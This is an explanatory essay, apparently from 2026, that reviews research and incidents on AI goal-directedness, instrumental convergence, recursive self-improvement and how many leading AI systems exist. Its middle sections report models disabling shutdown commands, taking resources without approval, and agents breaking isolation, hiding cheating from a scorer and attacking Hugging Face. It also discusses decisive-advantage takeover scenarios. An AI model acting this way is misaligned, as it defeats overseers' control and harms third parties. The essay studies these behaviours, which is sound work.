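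Drexler similarly thought in 2023 that pretrained models lacked goals and had only weak tendencies towards any particular character. He didn't find this very reassuring, because a model that can play any character can also play an AI that plans to conquer the world. If the model has access to real tools, it matters little that it is only playing a part.

The simulator view best fits a model that has had only pretraining. Developers then train the model to play one character, the helpful assistant, in nearly every conversation. Reinforcement learning goes further by rewarding results, even when the model reaches them in a way that no person in the training data would have. The more of a model's training takes this form, the less we can predict its behavior from its ability to imitate many characters.

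In 2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts published a list of counterarguments to the case for AI risk. She argued that an agent has a reason to transform the world only if it cares enough about the distant future. For example, someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time building up resources to play better. Grace also noted that "goal-directed" has several meanings, and that economic pressure may be enough to produce a weak form of goal-directedness but not the strong form that would be dangerous.

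A time limit doesn't make an agent harmless, though. It removes the reason to gather power for later, but the agent still has a reason to take whatever helps it now. If the chess player can win within the hour by stealing the opponent's notes, it has a reason to steal them even though its goal is short-term.

### How hard models try

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't make full use of what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two with this ratio:

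goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, full use of the model's ability would give 17.4 cm, and its actual towers average 16.8 cm. The model gains 1.8 cm over random choice out of a possible 2.4 cm, so its goal-directedness is 75 per cent. A weak model can still score 100 per cent if it makes full use of its ability.

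To estimate each model's ability, the researchers tested it on the separate parts of a task, then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had separately. The tasks involved measuring blocks with an inaccurate ruler, dividing them into two towers of nearly equal height and building the towers. In some tasks, the program replaced one in five of the model's actions with a random one and sometimes interrupted the model with an extract from Wikipedia.

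None of the eight models was clearly fully goal-directed when it had to gather information. They all measured each block fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then took only one of each block. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but didn't eliminate the difference.

The researchers also tested persistence by making a tower collapse partway through. The models that rebuilt it more readily were mostly those that scored well on the other tasks, so goal-directedness may be a fairly stable property of a model.

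But Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025, and left out models trained to reason at length because those models often invented the results of their own actions. The incidents of 2026 suggest that lack of effort is no longer the main problem. The tests also measured only how hard the models pursued a goal in their instructions, so they provide no evidence about whether a model has goals of its own.

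### Whether models have consistent goals

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such goals by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers then tried to give each outcome a value that would explain a model's choices:

probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

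Here μ is an outcome's average value to the model, σ is how much that value varies, and Φ converts the number in brackets into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. If the number in brackets is 1, the model chooses *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

The values explained the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of such triples, but the largest models formed one in less than 1 per cent. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60 per cent of the time.

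No developer is likely to have wanted some of the values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The results only partly fit Omohundro's theory. More capable models were less willing to accept large changes to their preferences, as he would have expected. But they were more averse to gaining power by force, and their preference for other kinds of power didn't grow with capability. Mazeika and colleagues added that they had not shown that models actively resist changes to their values.

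A consistent ranking of outcomes becomes a goal only if it affects what the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven newer models. After confirming that the models' choices were consistent, they asked for essays, translations, grant summaries and reports on technical failures, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. In each pair of attempts, the model ranked one promised outcome high and the other low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome had been promised.

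| Change to the request | How often judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An explicit appeal for more effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in describing the model's role | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference to the quality of the models' work, although the models could clearly do better when asked. They may not have believed that a sponsor would save lives in return for a good essay. Harmful outcomes did lower the quality, so the models took some account of the promised consequences.

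Other studies also suggest that models' preferences depend on how researchers measure them. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that leading models' cultural preferences were erratic and varied with context. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for various things. If the person would pay $10 for a mug and $25 for a lamp, they should be willing to pay $15 to swap the mug for the lamp, but no single set of dollar values could reproduce the models' answers. This is weaker evidence about a model's own goals, because the questions were about another person's preferences.

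*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions much better than their stated preferences did. So models may act on fairly stable trade-offs within a particular kind of task. Such trade-offs fall well short of the single set of goals, covering everything, that the early picture needs for many copies to work together without instructions.

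### Whether errors have a direction

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took a different approach and studied how models fail. A model with the wrong goal should make the same kind of error repeatedly, while a confused model's errors should point in all directions. The researchers divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Their measure of incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. In this invented example, the right answer is 10 and a model answers four times.

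| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 11, 15, 11, 15 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 100% |

The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

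The effect of model size depended on the difficulty of the question. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

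Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is evidence against the early picture, but incoherence is a share of total error, so it can rise while systematic error falls. If total error falls from 10 to 2 while incoherence rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the systematic part falls from 6 to 0.8 and the incoherent part from 4 to 1.2. In that case, the model has become better at whatever it is trying to do.

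The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believed the scoring rewarded what people wanted. They worried that if scoring rewarded something else, bias would come to dominate as models improved, because a capable model would reliably do the wrong thing. Defenders of the early picture are most concerned about long reinforcement learning on badly scored tasks, which this study hardly tests.

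### Breaking the rules to finish a job

Earlier experiments had found models behaving as Omohundro predicted. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes models that sometimes disabled a command to shut down halfway through a set of mathematics problems, even when explicitly told not to disable it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that a later analysis found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this behaviour.

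Their own experiment used ordinary office work with clearer rules. In one task, a model had to keep a cloud service from running out of money. It could cut costs or request an extension, but it could also take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, it had to finish an analysis before its computer was due to be switched off, and could interfere with the shutdown. The researchers ran each of ten models three times on eight versions of seven tasks, for a total of 1,680 runs.

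The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases, and the other eight models took it in about 2 per cent of their runs. Blocking the permitted route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling a model that success was critical had no comparable effect. The models therefore broke the rules mostly when they couldn't finish the job otherwise. This looks like persistence at a set task, since a system that wanted power for its own sake would also take it when the permitted route was open.

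Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, asked whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks makes such behaviour more common. They gave the same 76 prompts to successive versions of one model with 7 billion parameters. Another AI judged whether each response contained reasoning about such things as avoiding shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. Such reasoning appeared in 25 per cent of responses before preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and in 38 per cent after it. During reinforcement learning, the share reached 46 per cent and then fell to 12 per cent.

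If reinforcement learning steadily strengthened these tendencies, the share should have kept rising instead of falling after its peak. But a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69 per cent of responses on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak. The researchers also cut off responses at 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models often write more as training continues, so the cutoff could explain some of the later fall. The test measured written replies to prompts, and the training tasks were much shorter than the jobs companies now give agents.

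Yudkowsky's objection that an AI may hide its intentions applies to all these experiments. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good goals as systems become more capable, so low rates of rule-breaking are less reassuring in stronger models.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to exploit flaws in software. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and reasoning.

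METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to impossible tasks that many of the agents had received by mistake. These agents looked for a way to trick the program that scored the test. They quickly found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

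Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they tried hard to hide their cheating from the scorer. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model that the company described as highly persistent, and about 5 per cent came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents clearly planned over many steps and persisted against obstacles. It is less clear that they had the same goals across situations. Hundreds of them joined one project, but they were mostly copies of one model taking the same test. METR's explanation doesn't require any goal beyond the test, because everything the agents sought was useful for passing.

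The main exception is that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this. These agents may have come to treat the group's success as their task, or they may have been playing a loyal team member, as the simulator view would suggest. In either case, their objective changed during the work without anyone telling them to change it.

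A post on Planned Obsolescence by another investigator called the attack a major warning shot. A commenter on a copy of the post suggested that the system might just have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communication and concealment helped it do so. If that is right, the attack is only weak evidence that the models have lasting goals, because a system focused only on completing the test would probably have attacked too. It is much stronger evidence against relying on bounded tasks for safety, because the agents gathered allies and broke into another company's systems even though the test had a fixed aim.

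METR's investigation concentrated on a single week and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though METR said these agents were often unreliable. Greenblatt noted that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. That would make the July behaviour a habit, though not necessarily one with a purpose beyond each task.

In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This resembles the July incident more than Omohundro's chess robot, since a model can exceed its permissions simply because they get in the way of its job. If the model exceeded them for the same end in unrelated jobs, or after its work was finished, that would suggest a lasting goal.

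The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs caused such misbehaviour, and whether agents would have gone further under other conditions. If training on impossible or badly scored tasks taught the agents to cheat, better tasks might remove much of the problem. Investigators could also replace an agent's impossible task with a solvable one partway through. An agent that was attacking only to complete its task should then stop.

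## Whether AI is improving AI

OpenAI uses AI agents to help develop its next models. AI therefore already helps to improve AI, though not in the way the early picture described, and nobody has shown that this help will lead to runaway progress.

### Two kinds of loop

AI companies use one model to help people make the next one, and the first model's own parameters don't change in the process. A seed AI would instead work alone and rewrite itself.

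The model writes code for training programs and runs experiments that compare training methods. It also produces training data. For example, it can attempt a hard mathematics problem a hundred times, and the company can train the next model on the attempts that passed a check. That model may then solve similar problems on the first try. People still choose the research questions and decide when to start an expensive training run.

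Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how this loop developed at the company. Until 2023, staff wrote code much as people did at any other technology firm. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit entire files. According to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in October 2025 that the field had reached the stage of "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", but that AI was not yet improving itself.

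Drexler described this kind of loop in 2019, in which no system has to modify itself. He thought it was the most direct route to an intelligence explosion, and that people could guide and monitor the work from outside without slowing it much. His claim about oversight is still untested because people do so much of the work inside the loop.

The difference from a seed AI matters for speed mainly because training takes time. If a company needs three months to train each model, it can make at most four generations a year, however quickly its AI does the research. Even if each generation were twice as capable as the last, the gain would be 16-fold a year. That would be very fast, but still much slower than the rise within hours that Yudkowsky thought possible in 2008. Some improvements don't require a new model, though. For example, faster software for running the current model lets a company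 run more copies on the same chips almost immediately.

### The condition for a runaway

METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential or for a loop that runs without people. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity by asking when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the supply of people and chips stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

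Good had written that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Economists' models of research express this problem, which Yudkowsky had left open in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, in an equation:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

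Here *A* is the level of software (how much a developer can achieve with a given amount of computing power), *L* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves.

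While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does the research, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. If *L* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7 per cent less time. If λ is 0.4, each doubling takes about 7 per cent more time than the one before. In the table, β stays at 0.5 and the first doubling is assumed to take eight months, roughly the pace Ho and colleagues estimated for language models.

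| λ | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 15 months | 9.3 years |
| 0.5 | 8 months | 6.7 years |
| 0.6 | 4.3 months | 5 years |
| 1.0 | 11 days | 2.2 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. With λ at 0.6, the equation allows an unlimited number of doublings within about ten years, but for most of that time progress would look much as it does now. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to stall or to break through, with only a narrow range in between. The equation partly supports him, since growth stays steady only if λ exactly equals β. But when the two are close, growth speeds up or slows down so gradually that it could take years of data to tell which is happening.

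Progress can also be very fast without meeting the condition. A company that automated its research might suddenly have 100 times the research effort its staff had supplied. With λ at 0.4, this would multiply the pace by about 6.3 (100^0.4). The ten doublings in the first row would then take about 18 months instead of more than nine years. People might reasonably call that an explosion, even though each doubling would still take longer than the last.

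### Estimates of the exponents

The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate than either number separately. If software has improved at a steady rate while people did the research, λ/β equals software's rate of improvement divided by the growth rate of research effort. These are continuous rates, so a threefold yearly rise counts as ln 3. A runaway requires λ/β to be above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues assumed that software efficiency and research effort had both tripled each year. This puts λ/β at 1, the border between acceleration and slowdown. They also collected other estimates of software progress, ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole process of developing leading ones. With the same growth in effort, these would put λ/β between about 0.4 and 2.1.

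Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI, had reached a similarly uncertain result in 2025. They used a central estimate of 1.2 for the ratio, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought it about 60 per cent likely that automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, but only about 20 per cent likely that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

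Such estimates use the past growth of AI companies to predict what would happen if AI replaced their staff. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill concluded that the data were weak and that the models left out important features of AI research, and they recommended experiments instead. A commenter thought it would be more useful to study the tasks that AI would have to take over and the barriers to doing them, such as poor learning from small amounts of data. Studying those barriers would help predict when automation arrives, whereas the ratio is used to predict what happens afterwards.

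### Chips for experiments

AI systems that do research need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went mainly into experiments.

Suppose research effort is the square root of labour times the square root of computing power for experiments. If computing power stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by only 41 per cent. In the earlier example, the effective λ would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. That is below β, so each doubling of software would take about 15 per cent longer than the last, instead of 7 per cent less time. If neither input could replace the other, extra AI researchers would add nothing once experiments were using every available chip.

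Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute labour for computing power. In their main model, labour was a strong substitute, so a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop an intelligence explosion. In a second model, which took into account that experiments grow with the leading models, labour could hardly replace computing power. They had limited data on wages and on computing power for research.

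These opposite results come from different assumptions about how large an experiment has to be. A training method that needs half the computing power lets a company run twice as many experiments of the same size. But if researchers can trust a result only after testing it on a model nearly as large as the best ones, each experiment needs more computing power as models grow, which cancels the saving.

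Computing power may also limit how useful a new method is. A study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that better methods improved the efficiency of pretraining by about 2.5-fold a year for leading models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. They illustrate the problem with an extreme formula:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *T* is training compute, and min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of *A* and *T*. If *T* is 1,000, raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 raises capability from 10,000 to a million. Raising *A* further to 100,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a less pessimistic explanation for the finding, which is that companies looked for methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips each year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers could look for different methods.

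A company can use its revenue from better AI to buy more chips, train still better AI and earn more. This economic loop could in principle become self-sustaining even if AI did no research, but power stations and data centres take far longer to build than software takes to copy. Local opposition can also slow construction, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

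### Tasks that AI cannot speed up

Research may speed up for a while and then stall because AI is good at improving only some parts of a system. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to programs, then tests the results. In 2025, it made one part of the code for training Gemini 23 per cent faster. That part had taken up only about 5 per cent of total training time, so the change cut the total by about 1 per cent, and no further speedup of that part could have brought the saving above about 5 per cent.

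Tasks that only people can do have a similar effect. If they make up 20 per cent of the work, research can go at most five times as fast, even if AI completes everything else instantly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes more efficient AI, which does more research on the same chips but still needs people, from more capable AI, which reduces the share of tasks that need them. If that share falls from 20 to 10 per cent, the limit rises from five times the original speed to ten.

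The model therefore suggests that counting copies of an AI researcher could be misleading. A million copies of a system that can't judge which results to trust might still leave a few hundred people with more results than they can check. The model leaves out shortages of chips for experiments, so the true limit could be lower.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on its own use of AI. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its main projects. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the share was under 5 per cent before the preview release of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold.

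These figures are weak evidence of how fast research is moving. If researchers spend a quarter of their time writing code, an AI that did all of it instantly would let them do about a third more work. More lines of code aren't always better either, since a model may write 300 lines where an engineer would have written 100.

Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement by comparing its choices during AI research with those made by people. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Judgement matters more than the share of code because researchers need it to decide which experiments are worth the chips. But choosing well between options in an existing project is probably easier than thinking of a new one.

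In September, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. The company also reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. METR later estimated the speed-up at Anthropic, but the margin of error was too wide to show whether it was above or below twofold.

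OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The company used the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. OpenAI reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully.

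OpenAI's researchers are using the agents more. Willison (2026) describes a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from close to zero in February to about $150 by June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guessed that the steep rise from late July began when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for staff had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, so it is hard to tell from this figure how important the agents had become.

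### Tests of AI researchers

Independent tests show less impressive results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements averaging about 4 per cent each, much as Hanson would have expected. METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain took people around 16 hours and cost about $2,500, mostly because so many ideas failed.

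METR then gave six AI models a highly optimised version from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000. The same money would have paid people to find a gain of roughly 4 per cent. The AI agents made only small contributions. The test was hard because contestants had already found the easy improvements. But a company's leading training code is also highly optimised, so a self-sustaining loop would need AI to keep finding improvements at this stage.

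*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps harvest apples. The robot may quickly pick all the low apples and leave the high ones for people. Its early results would then be a poor guide to how much it could pick in a year. A better AI can reach higher branches, so its contribution depends on how quickly its reach improves compared with how quickly the apples run out. This is another form of the comparison between λ and β.

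Much of AI research lacks a clear score like the speedrun's. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A trial of GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else works on their question. Still, the results fit the companies' own figures, in which AI does far more of the coding than of the judging.

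Naam asked in September where the intelligence explosion was, and interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's success rates had risen by October, but his question is still fair, because higher success rates show that the agents have improved, not that they are making the next agents improve faster. METR's study of Anthropic, in which METR credited AI with most of the speed-up there, is better evidence of that.

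### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index to roughly estimate how close AI has come to self-sustaining acceleration. Judging from past models, a tenfold gain in software efficiency raises the index by about 15 points. If λ/β is 1, those 15 points must raise research effort tenfold for progress to keep its pace without more people or chips. That is about 15 per cent more research effort per point, or closer to 17 per cent if the gains compound.

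They compared this with the experience of Anthropic's engineers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. A self-sustaining loop would have needed roughly a twelvefold gain.

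Even 9 per cent is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and making engineers faster doesn't provide more chips for experiments. In a wider METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4 per cent per point.

The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast software has been improving. The table shows how the threshold changes if research effort has tripled each year.

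| Yearly gain in software efficiency | λ/β | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough. But that estimate is more recent than the threefold one, and research effort has probably grown faster since companies began using coding agents. If effort also grew tenfold a year, the threshold would return to 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, and METR's note on the paper says that a substantial acceleration can't be ruled out.

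The paper suggests another way to estimate the gain per point, which is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI by a measure of how much a better model is worth compared with more copies. Older studies put that measure between 0.15 and 0.3. For a gain of 15 per cent per point, companies would therefore have to spend at least half, and perhaps all, of their research budgets on running AI. The share was probably still much smaller in mid-2026, though OpenAI's figures suggest it was growing fast.

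This is consistent with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up. AI that makes researchers more productive raises the pace of progress even if the feedback is too weak to keep raising it. The 9 per cent average also covers a period when AI's help grew from almost nothing, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

Recursive improvement is only one possible route to superintelligence. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also discuss larger versions of existing systems, new kinds of AI and large groups of cooperating agents. They estimate that better chips, greater spending and more efficient software together raise effective compute about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow a thousandfold in three years even without runaway self-improvement. They think feedback from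 AI improving AI could make growth faster than exponential, but that limits would eventually slow it, producing an S-shaped curve. Since AI has only just begun to automate AI research, nobody knows at what point growth would slow.

Forecasts depend heavily on the exact question. In a 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without people. These forecasts are compatible, because an AI could do all the work of building its successor and still find improvements no faster than people had.

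Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. The feedback loop requires only the skills that improve AI software, so AI could get much better at those while remaining mediocre at running a business or planning a scientific programme. In the early picture, a system good enough to redesign itself would be good at nearly everything else. If that is wrong, a company could gain a large lead in AI research without a similar lead in the rest of the economy.

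## How many leading systems there are

A company far ahead in AI research might build the one system that comes to control everything else, as the early picture predicted. Whether AI is heading that way depends partly on what people count, because "few" can mean at least four things.

| What there might be few of | What to count | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Companies able to train a model near the front | About nine, with two well ahead |
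| Base models | Pretrained networks from which other models descend | A few from each developer |
| Running copies | Separate processes using a model at the same time | Thousands at least |
| Independent sets of goals | Systems, or groups of systems, whose aims could conflict | Unknown |

The early picture depends on there being few independent sets of goals. A single company might run a million copies of one model for a million customers, with some copies bargaining for buyers and others for sellers. These copies would have no common aim, even though they shared a developer and a base model. In contrast, ten companies might each train a system, and all ten systems might end up with the same goal and help one another achieve it. Having ten companies would then give people little protection.

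### What a lead has to achieve

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) calls a world under one ultimate decision-maker a singleton. He describes it as able to defeat any threat to its position and control the main features of its territory, such as taxes. A world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. It may contain many different people and machines with their own aims, as a democracy does. It could even form without conquest if all sufficiently advanced individuals came to hold the same basic values, because Bostrom counts those individuals and their shared values as one agency.

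A technological lead could also result in a single leading system. Bostrom calls a lead decisive if it gives its owner enough advantages to dominate the world completely. The lead has to be large enough for its owner to stop rivals before they catch up. Bostrom thought a few months' head start in strong superintelligence could be enough, so the leading project might gain a decisive advantage even without a fast takeoff.

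In the 2014 discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, readers tried to work out how large the margin would have to be. Christiano pointed out that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have only a modest share of world output even if its productivity rose 10,000-fold. After a 1,000-fold rise, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. AI companies are now much larger than that team. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion. A company of that size would need roughly a 150-fold rise in productivity to match the $1 billion team after a 10,000-fold rise.

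Other readers thought a leader wouldn't need to outproduce the world. Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards, though disease and many local allies helped them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, added that an AI could find allies too, for example by advising one side in a war. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to production than to fighting. He thought someone was more likely to seize a dominant company's assets by force than the company was to start taking everyone else's. He agreed with Bostrom that very rapid progress could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it came as a surprise. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

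### How many companies can compete

Barnett's argument about shared costs, which he used against Drexler's picture of many separate services, also implies there will be few developers. Training a leading model has a huge fixed cost, and customers have little reason to pay for a much worse one. Barnett thought a company two orders of magnitude behind the leader would have practically no market share.

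Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show that the amount of compute alone doesn't decide who can compete.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 149.7 |

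Epoch AI labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative. If they are roughly right, Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 about six months later with almost 100 times less compute. Companies that train later have better methods and can learn from the leader's models. Barnett's threshold therefore makes more sense for two companies training at the same time with equally good methods.

The computation is also still affordable for a large company. If a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second costs $2 an hour to rent, training would have cost about $700 million for Grok 4, $90 million for GPT-5 and $13 million for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Experiments and failed attempts cost much more than the final run. If that run takes only a tenth of a company's research computing, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, developing a model like Grok 4 takes about $7 billion of computing. That is roughly a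 tenth of Anthropic's revenue, so the market can support several developers, though it might not if training costs keep growing faster than sales.

By June 2026, nine companies had released a model within about 12 points of the best score. The last column converts each gap into time at the index's usual pace of about 15 points a year.

| Developer | Best released model | Score | Months behind at the usual pace |
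|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | less than 1 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 6 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 10 |

The lead has changed often. GPT-4 held first place on the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus. The median time in first place was about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, though, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

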